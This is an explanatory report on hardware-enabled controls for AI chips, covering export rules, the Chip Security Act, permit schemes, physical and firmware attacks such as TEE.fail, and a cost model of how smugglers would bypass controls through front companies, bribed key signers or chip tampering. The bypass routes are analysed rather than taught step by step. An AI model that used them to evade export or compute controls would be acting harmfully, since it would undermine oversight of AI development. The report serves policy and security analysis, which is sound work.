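# Bypassing on-chip AI controls through insiders, procurement and deception

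## What on-chip controls on AI chips do and who operates them

On-chip controls are features of an AI chip, or of the firmware that runs on it, that report where or how someone is using the chip, limit what it can do, or stop it from working. Policy papers usually call them hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs). Interest in them comes mostly from export control. The United States restricts foreign sales of the most powerful AI chips, but its officials cannot reliably find out who holds a chip once it has left the country. A control inside the chip would travel with it. People would still have to run that control, including officials who approve buyers and engineers who guard cryptographic keys, and anyone who can deceive or bribe the right person may not need to tamper with the chip.

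### AI chips, export licences and resellers

An AI chip is a processor built to do the huge number of simple parallel calculations needed to train and run AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first made for video games. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, though a leading developer may use more than 100,000 of them to train a model. Very few companies can make these chips. The American firm Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch firm ASML supplies the key machines. Governments that want a say over AI development look to the hardware because a GPU can't be copied the way data or an algorithm can.

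The US government worries that China will use the best chips for military and surveillance purposes, and more broadly that advanced AI could help someone mount cyberattacks or design biological weapons. In October 2022 the Commerce Department imposed sweeping restrictions on AI chip sales to China. A year later it tightened them and began to require export licences, which give legal permission to ship, for dozens of other countries that it suspected of passing chips on to China. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the rules and keeps the Entity List, a list of blacklisted organisations that exporters check their customers against.

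A front company, meaning a firm that buys in its own name for a hidden user, can pass a check against the list simply by being new. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, pointed out in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) that a person can set up a shell company online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it and add it to the list. Once a front company has the chips, it can send them to a user or country other than the one it declared, which is known as diversion.

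A GPU only works inside a server with ordinary processors, networking and cooling, so server makers buy many of the chips and build them into finished machines. Distributors and resellers then find customers, especially abroad. Each sale makes a company further from Nvidia and BIS responsible for knowing the customer. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) spoke to the sales chief of one such reseller, International Computer Concepts, an Illinois firm with a hub in Malaysia. The sales chief said that the firm's honest Malaysian customers had already passed screening and background checks and now faced a new layer of compliance. That layer came from rules that BIS issued in November 2026, which require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. BIS also wanted to stop Chinese firms from going to third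 countries to rent computing power that they could not lawfully import as hardware.

### Four kinds of control

Location verification is any method of checking where a chip is after its sale, with the aim of catching diversion. Some methods involve no electronics, such as a visit by an inspector or a declaration signed by the owner. In the ping-based version, a trusted server sends the chip a signal, the chip signs its reply with its own secret key, and the round-trip time puts an upper limit on its distance from the server. That may be enough to show that a chip is outside China without revealing its exact address or what it is computing. A ping does not stop a diverted chip from working, so someone has to read the result and act on it.

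Offline licensing goes further by allowing a chip to run only while it holds a valid, cryptographically signed permit. A meter on the chip counts its work, for instance in clock cycles, and when the permitted amount runs out, the chip slows down or stops until its operator loads another permit. The licensing is "offline" because the chip checks the signature itself, without a live connection to the issuer. A stolen or smuggled chip would soon stop being useful. CNAS sees a second benefit, since owners who need new permits can also be made to install security updates. Intel already sells something similar called Intel On Demand, in which customers pay for licences that unlock features of a processor they own.

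Attestation is a signed statement from a chip about its identity or the software it is running. In workload attestation, the chip measures its own activity, ideally in a protected area that the owner's software cannot alter, and signs the figures so that an outsider can tell they came from that device. This is meant to catch a developer who hides a large training run or understates its size. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, told developers to report any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Signed measurements would let a regulator check such a report, but would not show that it was complete. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a developer could spread a training run over several data centres or cloud providers. The figures from each reporting chip would still be accurate, so the regulator has to know from some other source how many chips should be reporting.

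The off-switch comes in two forms, which differ in whether officials must act to keep a chip running or to stop it. *Secure, Governable Chips* (CNAS, 2024) describes a design in which a security module blocks the chip unless its firmware is current and, where the rules require one, it has an up-to-date operating licence. This chip is off by default, so if it needs a licence, it stops when nobody renews it. A chip with an ordinary "kill switch" keeps running until someone sends a command to disable it. Its owner could therefore keep it running by bribing an official to do nothing, but the same bribe would not help the owner of a chip whose licence had to be renewed.

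After Chinese authorities questioned the security of its chips in 2025, Nvidia publicly said that the chips contained no kill switches or hidden back doors and argued that both were a bad idea. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* noted in reply that ping-based location checks need neither.

Some proposals also limit how many chips can exchange data at high speed, to keep a buyer from assembling a cluster big enough for frontier training. A regulator could raise the limit for a trusted customer with a signed instruction, so the same sort of person who controls a permit would also control this limit.

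### The life of a permit

Offline licensing involves the most people, so it best shows where a scheme depends on them. A permit is signed data that the chip reads. It is different from an export licence, and no US law yet requires chips to have permits. CNAS proposes that the manufacturer or a regulator issue them. O'Gara and colleagues leave the choice of issuer open as mainly a matter of policy, and mention that several parties, perhaps several governments, could have to issue permits together.

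1. Someone approves the buyer. Compliance staff at the seller look into who the customer is, who owns it and where the chips will go. If the sale needs an export licence, a BIS licensing officer reviews the application. Both depend heavily on papers that the buyer supplies. If they approve a front company, every later step can work perfectly for the wrong customer.

2. Someone registers the chip. The factory gives each chip a device ID that nobody can change afterwards, and a record-keeper ties that ID to an owner and an address. CNAS accepts that on-chip controls would need a system of this kind for tracking ownership. The record has to follow the chip through resale, repair and scrapping, so it is only as good as the reports from distributors and data-centre managers. A manager who writes off a working chip as broken has removed it from view.

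3. Someone signs the permit. It names the device ID, carries a serial number and states how much computing it allows. The issuer then signs it with a signing key, the secret number that makes a permit count as genuine. Two groups matter at this step: the staff who guard the key, and the larger group who can tell the signing system what to sign. A thief with the key can forge permits for any chip that trusts it. A clerk who is fooled into sending one bad request through produces a perfectly genuine permit.

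4. The chip checks the permit. It tests the signature against a public key stored in memory that the owner cannot alter, and it rejects a permit made out to another device or one with a serial number that it has already passed. No person takes part at that moment. The people came earlier: engineers wrote the firmware, and factory staff loaded the device ID and the public key. They also come later, because whoever can sign a firmware update can probably switch the check off.

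5. The permit runs out and the operator asks for another. Now a reviewer has to decide whether the chip is still where it should be and with whom it should be. The evidence may be a ping, a workload report or the notes of an inspector who visited the site. Small permits give the reviewer more chances to catch a problem, but they also mean more renewals, and with hundreds of thousands of chips in use nobody is going to read each request with care.

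6. Someone handles the exceptions. Chips fail at a steady rate in large clusters, so operators will need permits for replacements at short notice. Networks go down, and firms move equipment. Governments may also decide that a certain customer or country should have chips that the rules would deny it. Each of these calls for an official or a support engineer with the power to override the normal procedure.

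The signature check in step four is the part that engineers can make most reliable, but it shows only whether the key holder signed this permit for this device. Whether the key holder should have signed it depends on what people did in the first three steps.

### Human channels

A human channel is a way to bypass a control through a person's authority, error or dishonesty, without breaking the hardware. Convincing the record-keeper that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur when it is elsewhere uses a human channel, whereas extracting a secret key from the chip with laboratory equipment is an attack on the hardware. The person involved in a human channel may be corrupt, but may equally be rushed, badly trained or following a foolish instruction exactly.

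What the attacker needs from that person depends on the aim.

| Aim | Main obstacle | People whose help or mistake would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Getting chips | Customer checks and export licences | Sales and compliance staff, resellers, BIS licensing officers |
| Running them without permission | Permits and off-switches | Key-holders, firmware signers, staff who approve renewals or exceptions |
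| Hiding a violation | Location checks, workload reports, audits | Record-keepers, inspectors, data-centre managers, analysts who read the results |

The chips on sale today will generally run for anyone who has them, so a smuggler needs only to get them and perhaps hide the fact for a while. Under offline licensing, a front company that now has to deceive a seller once would have to keep up the deception at every renewal for as long as it wanted to use the chips. This is the best reason to think that hardware controls reduce reliance on fallible people. But the controls would also create the jobs in the middle row of the table, which hardly exist today, and one of those jobs would involve holding a key that would be extremely valuable to some thieves.

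### The Chip Security Act

The first American law on on-chip controls will probably require much less than permits. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters he planned a bill requiring regulators to write rules for tracking chips after sale and for preventing chips without a proper export licence from booting up. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 and which Foster and others from both parties sponsored in the House, deals with tracking.

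The Chip Security Act would also let the Commerce Department choose the type of control. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026, and *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert, quotes its main clauses. The Commerce Secretary would have one year from enactment, up from 180 days in the original bill, to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether anyone has diverted the chips. It may be software, firmware, hardware or physical, and the text lists periodic on-site audits or inventories as an example. The department could therefore satisfy the law by having people visit data centres and count chips, without requiring any on-chip control. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or short-notice, which would give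 a dishonest owner time to prepare.

In July 2026 members of Congress moved to add the bill and two others to the defence authorisation act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Chow (2026) reported China's objection in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The effort gained speed in November after reports of a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and an executive of Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner that the US government suspects of helping China obtain restricted chips. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a growing consensus for limits, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

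Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the package on 3 December, according to a Politico report relayed in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, says this was the last approval the measures needed before they could be added to the defence bill. Of the two companion measures, the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act concerns chipmaking equipment. As of 4 December, negotiators had not yet published the final text of the defence bill, and the Chip Security Act was not yet law.

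The industry has opposed the bill on the ground that it may be impossible to carry out. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, joined other trade bodies in asking for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation. In March 2026 it called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But in an interview with MIT Technology Review on 12 November, Foster described working on the technical questions with Nvidia's representatives. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises the interview, gives their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked for confirmation.

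That is one sponsor's memory of private conversations, which is weak evidence on its own, but Nvidia's own products support it. By December 2025 the company had built optional software that uses signal delay to indicate which country a chip is in, and had demonstrated it privately, according to *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, a Reuters story carried in The Standard. The resulting tool, Fleet Intelligence, now monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (firms that buy GPUs to rent out computing power) outside the United States.

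The cost does not look prohibitive either. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimated that the firmware update would cost under a million dollars and that pings would require 100 to 500 new servers, at about $25,000 a year each, Transformer reported in 2025. The servers would therefore cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year in total, which is little for an industry in which a single data centre can cost billions.

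A chipmaker can therefore collect location data from its chips. If that is all the trade association meant by "infeasible", the word is hard to defend, and "untested" is fairer. Cooperative customers install the tool to look after their own machines, so it has not been tested against an owner who wants it to report a false location. Nvidia would not elaborate when Reuters asked whether its technology could prevent smuggling.

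For now, Nvidia does much of the checking itself, though it profits from the sales. It visits customer sites after delivery. It has also begun asking neoclouds for lists of their customers before allocating chips to them, according to a report in The Information recounted in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). Its new head of compliance will report to Huang and the board, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Several of the jobs in the permit scheme, from approving the buyer to reading the location data, therefore already exist inside Nvidia, but they don't result in a permit.

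Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Congressman Foster intends to introduce a stricter bill in the new year, which would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. If it passed, someone would have to control the licensing.

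## How hard the hardware is to defeat, and what the proposals assume

A chip that checks its own permits is only useful if its owner can't alter the check. Chip designers have mostly tried to protect users' secrets from outsiders, but O'Gara and colleagues point out that with on-chip controls the users themselves could be the attackers. They would have physical access to the chip and as much time as they wanted. Researchers have therefore focused mostly on physical attacks by owners. Most also mention corrupt factories, smuggling or stolen keys, but they say much less about the people who would decide which chips may run.

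### Attackers in the proposals

O'Gara and colleagues classify attackers by how determined they are, using categories from CNAS. Some attackers spend little and badly want to avoid discovery. Covert attackers will spend a lot but still want to stay hidden, and open attackers don't mind being discovered. A control that only leaves evidence of tampering may work well against attackers who want to stay hidden, but not against open ones.

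O'Gara and colleagues consider how owners might defeat offline licensing by forging permits, reusing them, copying them to other chips, or tampering with the meter that counts the chip's work. In each case the owner attacks the chip or the permit, and the issuer is honest and well informed. Their discussion of location checks comes closer to covering attacks that work through people, since a chip owner might collude with an internet provider to distort the timing of signals.

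RAND, an American research organisation, published a working paper on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs) for export control in 2024. According to the abstract in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, it covers threats, ways the mechanisms could be compromised, and protections against attack. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, quotes the RAND paper's warning that the security features of Nvidia's H100 GPU "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Nvidia designed those features for cloud companies whose customers share machines.

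*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a more ambitious system called flexHEG. A separate "guarantee processor" would watch what an AI chip does and check it against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure would keep the owner from physically tampering with the device. Petrie and Aarne want outsiders to be able to confirm that nobody has planted flaws for insiders to exploit. They also warn that someone could divert some of the components before the guarantee processor is installed.

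*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the companion paper on treaties, gives the most attention to people. It discusses compromised factories, devices diverted to secret data centres, and stockpiles of chips without the mechanism. Aarne and Petrie suggest background checks on factory staff, on-site observers from rival blocs, and random allocation of finished devices so that nobody can arrange to buy a doctored batch. They would also test a random sample of perhaps one device in a thousand.

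If inspectors test each device with probability *p*, and an attacker slips in *n* doctored ones, the chance that they test at least one doctored device is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At a sampling rate of one in a thousand, that chance is about 10% for 100 doctored devices and 63% for 1,000, and it is almost certain for 10,000. Sampling therefore protects well against someone who needs a large cluster, but poorly against someone who wants to steal a powerful model, which Aarne and Petrie think might take a single compromised device. The calculation assumes that the testers recognise a doctored chip when they see one, and that nobody has bribed them.

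Corrupt suppliers are also a recognised problem outside AI policy. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, offers a framework and metrics for deciding where security spending would do the most good.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, designs a lock to resist a secret, non-state project with a budget of about $1 billion trying to unlock at least 10,000 chips. Petrie considers hardware backdoors and the theft of signing keys, but explicitly leaves out how to decide which chips to authorise. Several other proposals also leave a similar question to others.

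| Work | Insiders, supply-chain attacks or smuggling that it names | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
| O'Gara and colleagues | Diversion of chips, hidden changes to chips, collusion with an internet provider | How to issue permits |
| Petrie and Aarne | Insiders who exploit planted flaws, diversion of components | Who approves new rules, a matter for the companion paper |
| Aarne and Petrie | Compromised factories, secret data centres, front companies | Vetting buyers |
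| Petrie | Hardware backdoors, theft or deletion of signing keys | Who authorises use, and on what grounds |
| Ansari | Backdoors from a design house or factory, re-export through third countries | How governments would share the power to disable chips |

The proposals address security at the factory as well as in the hardware, and some also address the security of stored keys. They leave a gap in the approval process, where someone with a convincing but false application can get a genuine permit.

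### Smuggled chips and the limits of verification

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a chip that only produces evidence can't physically prevent a violation or force its owner to hand the evidence over. Owners comply because of outside threats, such as losing future sales or facing sanctions, and the people most likely to misuse chips are the least likely to care about those threats. Verification also can't stop a determined buyer who already has the chips from smuggling them out of the authorities' reach. The remedy is to vet buyers in advance, "which flexHEG cannot help with."

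Aarne and Petrie describe how a government might let some of its chips "go missing" on their way to a secret data centre and blame ordinary losses. The excuse works only if chips go missing for innocent reasons fairly often, so keeping records of broken and scrapped devices would make it harder to use.

Enforcement works better against smuggling, since it can stop a smuggled chip from working. With renewable permits, the issuer has to learn about the diversion before refusing renewal. Fixed rules built into a chip block forbidden work whoever owns it, so nobody has to detect the diversion first. Aarne and Petrie think that fixed rules on all new AI chips could reduce or even remove the need to track who has each one.

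The strongest version of the case that hardware can replace fallible people is that it could make a register of chips unnecessary. Aarne and Petrie say this would require perfectly tamper-proof devices, rules that always block violations, and no worry about chips made without the mechanism. They consider it very unlikely that all three conditions would hold when governments first came to rely on the system.

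### Tamper evidence and tamper response

Engineers use several terms for protection against physical attack. A tamper-resistant device makes an attack too expensive for some attackers. A tamper-evident device lets an inspector notice an attack quickly and cheaply but doesn't prevent it. A tamper-respondent device reacts when it detects interference, for example by deleting its secret keys. A tamper-proof device is one that no relevant attacker could defeat within their budget, and nobody has shown that an AI chip meets that standard.

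The tamper protection a scheme needs depends on its purpose. Petrie and Aarne argue that tamper evidence is enough for verification, as long as nobody could tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed. Enforcing a rule about future use requires more, because an owner willing to break the rule openly would open the enclosure and keep using the device. In that case, the device must disable itself permanently before the owner can bypass the rule or extract the device's keys. O'Gara and colleagues list ways to do this, from blowing internal fuses to fracturing the silicon.

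Tamper evidence is cheaper, and CNAS calls it a relatively feasible next step that could be sufficient where occasional inspections are possible. But it requires an inspector, and a broken seal is useless if nobody visits the data centre or if the inspector has agreed to overlook it.

A device that disables itself when it detects tampering doesn't need anyone to inspect it in person, but false alarms can be expensive. AI chips run hot and fail fairly often, and an enclosure that keeps attackers out also makes cooling and repairs harder. In a cluster of thousands of chips, even a low rate of false alarms could interrupt training, and it would add to the urgent requests for replacements and exceptions that someone has to grant.

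### Thousands of off-switches on one chip

Petrie's embedded off-switch tries to make physical tampering impractically laborious. Petrie would scatter thousands of small, independent "security blocks" across the chip, so that an attacker couldn't succeed by getting past a single check, as they could with most locks. Each block would do a simple but essential part of the chip's ordinary work, such as adding numbers or routing data.

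Each block starts with an allowance of zero when the chip powers on. It generates a random number and sends it to the authoriser, probably through the chip's owner. The authoriser signs a permit for that number and sends it back. The block checks the signature and tops up its allowance, which then falls by one with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its share of the work, and the chip's calculations go wrong. The owner can't save a permit for later because the next request will contain a different random number.

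Petrie's chip is off by default because there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet. The blocks hold only public keys, so in the main design the chip contains no secret for the owner to extract. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

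Petrie estimates that each block would need about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would add 400 million, or only 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari thinks this estimate leaves little room for the extra circuitry that smartcards and payment terminals have needed to resist attacks on their cryptography. Ansari also considers hardware off-switches technically plausible but says they have no working prototype.

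In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand blocks each and two permits a day for every block, which comes to two billion permits a day. Software would have to issue practically all of them, and the people who maintained its list of approved chips would have far more influence over who could compute than anyone physically attacking a chip under a microscope.

### Attacks that do not scale, and attacks that do

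Ansari sorts attackers into three tiers by their resources. Commercial firms that want to avoid fees or reporting would mostly look for software flaws or disguise what they were computing. Well-funded non-state groups in permissive countries could also attack selected chips physically with commercially available tools. States have specialised laboratories that can take a chip apart and edit its circuits.

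Even a state would have to edit or probe each chip individually, which Ansari calls economically implausible for thousands of chips. A hardware control would then be good enough if defeating it cost the first two groups more than compliance, and if tampering by a state left traces that others could find. Ansari compares this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for signs that a country has diverted nuclear material but can't physically stop it from doing so.

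That is convincing for a large cluster, within limits. Petrie imagines an attacker with $1 billion and 10,000 chips to unlock, who could spend $100,000 on each chip. A physical attack would have to be very expensive, or likely to ruin the chip, to deter such an attacker. Some aims also require few chips. O'Gara and colleagues note that if a rule limits how many chips can work together, a small number of compromised devices might be enough to link clusters that are supposed to be separate.

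A class break is an attack that, once found, works on every device of the same design. The attacker may spend years and millions of dollars breaking the first chip and almost nothing on each later one. Ansari gives a similar example of the more serious threat from states, in which a backdoor inserted during design, packaging or manufacture would be present in an entire production run. Inserting it would probably also require an insider's help, or at least carelessness.

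The entertainment industry has long had the same problem with copy protection, which also tries to control a device in its owner's hands. The technical blogger struct (2024) considers on-chip controls and copy protection conceptually very similar. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a more direct example, the ÆPIC Leak, which was a mistake in processor microcode (the built-in instructions beneath ordinary software). An attacker could use it to extract secrets and forge attestations with software alone.

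Ten thousand identical security blocks would not protect against a flaw in their shared design. Petrie therefore recommends several designs on each chip, with different kinds of cryptography and ideally some blocks that use none, and separate signing keys for different batches of chips. O'Gara and colleagues also suggest varying designs between chips, so that one successful attack works on only a fraction of them. This variety takes money and engineering time, which chipmakers rushing to release a product may not want to spend.

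### What it costs to forge an attestation

The evidence on current hardware is worse for reporting than for off-switches. Attestation today usually relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor meant to keep its contents secret even from someone who controls the rest of the machine. The manufacturer puts a signing key in the device, and the TEE uses it to sign a report identifying the software it is running.

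In 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed *TEE.fail*, an attack on recent Intel and AMD server processors. It requires physical access, but the researchers carried it out with less than $1,000 of equipment that hobbyists could buy second-hand. They obtained attestation keys from machines that counted as fully up to date and trusted. According to SecurityWeek, such keys can also compromise Nvidia's protected mode for GPUs, letting an attacker run AI workloads without the protection. The system would still appear protected to a remote checker.

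Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, describes two attacks related to TEE.fail, called WireTap and Battering RAM, whose hardware cost between $50 and $1,000. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD intends to issue mitigations for TEE.fail, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that a real fix requires a change to the processor. The manufacturers had always excluded physical attacks from the threats they promised to resist, but that is little help to anyone relying on attestation, since extracting a key "completely invalidates attestation guarantees" (*πCreds*, 2026).

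*TEE Anchor* also notes that machines in tightly guarded cloud data centres are safer because attackers can't reach them. This is much more reassuring to a bank that rents computers from a reputable cloud company than to an export-control official, whose suspect may own the data centre and employ the guards.

Some false attestations would require no attack on the processor. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* points out that nothing in the design of remote attestation stops a manufacturer from colluding with a spy agency to produce valid attestations for a fake machine. Even if no manufacturer has done this, a foreign government asked to trust American chips would want a reason to rule it out.

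These attacks would let someone lie about what a machine is doing but would not make a locked chip run. They would damage a permit scheme if the issuer relied on forged reports when deciding whether to renew a permit.

### Firmware and flaws found by AI

The quickest way to add controls to existing chips is to change their firmware, which is software, and by 2026 AI models had become very good at finding software flaws. Ansari mentions an early sign of this kind of change in small embedded processors, where automated tools rediscovered security flaws that people had previously found only by manual analysis. A class break in firmware is therefore likely to become cheaper to find, and within reach of firms that could never afford a semiconductor laboratory.

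Aarne and Petrie observe that a model that finds vulnerabilities is useful to both defenders and attackers. A chipmaker can use one to search its own code before release, and it has the advantage of having the source code. After release the advantage may shift to the attacker, because the chipmaker has to write a fix, sign it and get it onto every chip, while the owner of a diverted chip only has to keep the old version.

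On modern chips, Secure Boot lets a device run only firmware signed by its manufacturer, and rollback protection stops the owner from going back to an older version. Neither forces the owner to install an update that fixes a flaw. Expiring permits could do so if renewal required the update. But if the flaw let the owner bypass the permit check, the owner would never need to renew.

Petrie's hardwired blocks would have no firmware of their own to attack, but no update could correct a mistake in their circuits. The maker can correct mistakes in firmware, so the people who approve and sign updates keep their power over the chips for as long as the chips are in use. If AI finds more flaws, those people will also have to sign more updates in a hurry.

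### Where the hardware is the strong part

Hardware is likely to be the strongest part of a scheme when the attacker needs thousands of chips, the chips stop working without fresh permits, and there is no single flaw to exploit in all of them. A smuggler with a warehouse full of chips like Petrie's would find it very hard to defeat them by working on each one under a microscope. That protection is years away. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in flexHEG hardware would displace the others in frontier AI development between 3.7 and 7.9 years after a manufacturer began work.

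Until then, most controls would have to rely on firmware and on security features that chipmakers designed for less hostile customers. The hardware may well be the weak part if the owner can examine a machine in private and needs only a forged report, or if one software flaw unlocks every chip. The strength of the hardware doesn't matter for chips with no controls on them, which are what smugglers have been buying.

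Better hardware also can't determine who should be allowed to use it. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) propose circuits that would slow a chip down when an AI system running on it seemed dangerous. They assume that neither an AI model nor a human attacker can alter those circuits. One of their two options for triggering the slowdown is a signed command from a trusted authority. Even if that assumption holds, an attacker could prevent the command from being sent by keeping the authority from noticing the danger, without tampering with the chip.

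## Why an attacker picks the cheapest route: the economics

An attacker needs only one way round a control, and will usually choose the one that costs least after allowing for the risk of punishment. Making a chip harder to tamper with therefore helps only if tampering was the attacker's cheapest option, or close to it. A study of bank fraud suggests that criminals behave roughly this way.

### The cheapest-route model

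A route, here, is a complete plan for getting round the controls. Three numbers describe the cost of route *i*:

- *F*<sub>i</sub> is the fixed cost, which the attacker pays once, whatever the number of chips. Equipping a laboratory is a fixed cost, and so is setting up a company.
- *v*<sub>i</sub> is the extra cost of each chip.
- *P*<sub>i</sub> is the expected penalty, meaning the chance of getting caught multiplied by the loss that would follow. A 2% chance of losing $100 million counts as $2 million.

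For *n* chips, the attacker compares the routes and pays the lowest total:

*C*(*n*) = min<sub>i</sub> (*F*<sub>i</sub> + *nv*<sub>i</sub> + *P*<sub>i</sub>)

The attacker goes ahead only if running the chips is worth more than *C*(*n*).

The figures in this example are invented. A smuggling ring has 10,000 chips in a warehouse and wants to run them for a year, but it lacks the permits they need. It could pay engineers to alter the chips one by one. It could bribe someone who can get permits signed. Or it could resell the chips on paper to a front company, which would claim to run an approved data centre and apply for permits in the ordinary way.

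| Route | Fixed cost *F* | Cost per chip *v* | Expected penalty *P* | Total for 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altering chips one by one | $1 million | $20,000 | $0.1 million | $201.1 million |
| Bribing a licence signer | $3 million | $50 | $12 million | $15.5 million |
| Reselling through a front company | $0.2 million | $1,000 | $2 million | $12.2 million |

The ring chooses the front company, which costs $12.2 million. It would make the same choice if the chipmaker doubled the cost of tampering with the chips to $402.1 million. Tampering would have to become about 94% cheaper than it is now before the ring switched to it.

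The permit check is still useful because it raised the ring's cost of switching on the chips from zero to $12.2 million. A ring that expected to earn only $10 million would give up. But once the attacker is avoiding the check, money spent on strengthening it further is wasted.

The cheapest route depends on the number of chips. Altering them by hand has a modest fixed cost and a high cost per chip, so it is cheapest for a ring with fewer than 58 chips. The front company is cheapest from 58 to about 13,500 chips. Above that, bribery is cheapest, because a signer who has already taken the money can approve more permits at little extra cost. For 20,000 chips, the front company would cost $22.2 million and bribery $16 million. A class break would resemble a fourth route with a high fixed cost and almost no cost per chip, so it would also suit an attacker with many chips.

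Penalties can also change which route is cheapest. Suppose investigators get better at exposing front companies, and the expected penalty for using one rises from $2 million to $8 million. With 10,000 chips, that route now costs $18.2 million, so the ring bribes the signer for $15.5 million instead. The $6 million increase in the expected penalty raises the ring's cost by only $3.3 million. If the authorities then raise the expected penalty for bribery to $20 million, the ring goes back to using a front company.

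The ring would prefer altering 10,000 chips by hand only if the expected penalty on each of the other two routes rose to nearly $200 million. For 1,000 chips, about $20 million on each would be enough.

### How thieves robbed cash machines

Banks faced a similar choice between stronger cryptography and better-run offices when they introduced cash machines. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, advised British customers who were suing their banks over withdrawals they said they had never made. According to his 2015 talk *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail*, 2,000 people sued 13 banks. For his original study, *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), he interviewed former bank employees and criminals, read victims' statements and searched the literature.

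Many banks calculated a customer's PIN from the account number, using a number called the PIN key. Like the signing key in a permit scheme, it had to stay secret, because anyone who had it could forge a card for any customer. The industry introduced the security module, essentially a PC in a safe, to keep the key from the bank's own programmers. It was meant to ensure that systematic fraud would require at least two members of staff to collude.

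The cryptography did have weaknesses. Researchers at a Canadian bank had estimated that finding one of the keys that protected traffic between banks would cost about £30,000 in specialist computer time. Anyone who found it could decrypt every PIN that the bank sent or received over the network. Anderson thought organised criminals could easily afford this, but described no case of them doing so. Only two of the weaknesses Anderson listed in encryption products had led to losses, and both could equally be put down to poor implementation.

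Thieves had easier methods. A bank clerk in Hastings issued an extra card for a customer's account and made 43 withdrawals of £200. When the customer complained, the bank didn't believe her, and it caught the clerk only because he confessed. A maintenance engineer in Scotland fitted a cash machine with a small computer that recorded account numbers and PINs. Two men in Winchester stood in queues, watched people type their PINs, and picked up the discarded receipts, on which the bank had printed the full account number.

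At one bank, several departments worked together to ensure that no employee handled unissued cards and PINs alone. Then a protégé of the deputy managing director abolished the rule to cut costs, without consulting anyone. Losses rose tenfold, although the cryptography had not changed. The managers who understood why kept quiet to protect their careers.

Procedures for guarding keys often failed because people found them tedious. Two officials were supposed to type separate halves of a key into each cash machine, so that neither knew the whole key. Branch managers were often happy to give both halves to the maintenance engineer because they disliked waiting while the engineer worked. Some security modules produced warnings that could reveal a programmer experimenting with a live system, but few banks had written software to pass them on to anyone.

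Anderson concluded that "the threat model was completely wrong". Designers had prepared for criminals with the skills of a government codebreaking agency and assumed that banks would install and manage the equipment competently.

The study isn't a random sample of frauds, because Anderson was working for the customers and thefts that nobody noticed couldn't be included. Some of the losses came from bad design, such as the printed account numbers, and didn't require a dishonest employee. The study is good evidence that criminals avoided difficult attacks when easy ones were available, but weaker evidence about how often the easy attack involved an insider.

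### Weakest links, total effort and best shots

The bank's tenfold loss followed from one person's decision, but protection doesn't always depend on the least careful person. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three ways individual efforts can combine. They may add up. The result may instead equal the smallest effort, as with a chain in which each person is responsible for one link, or the largest effort, when one person's success is enough for everybody.

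Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied these rules to computer security and illustrated them with city walls. Total effort matters if a wall's strength depends on the builders' combined work. The weakest link matters if attackers can climb over the wall at its lowest point. The best shot matters if the city has several walls and only the highest one counts.

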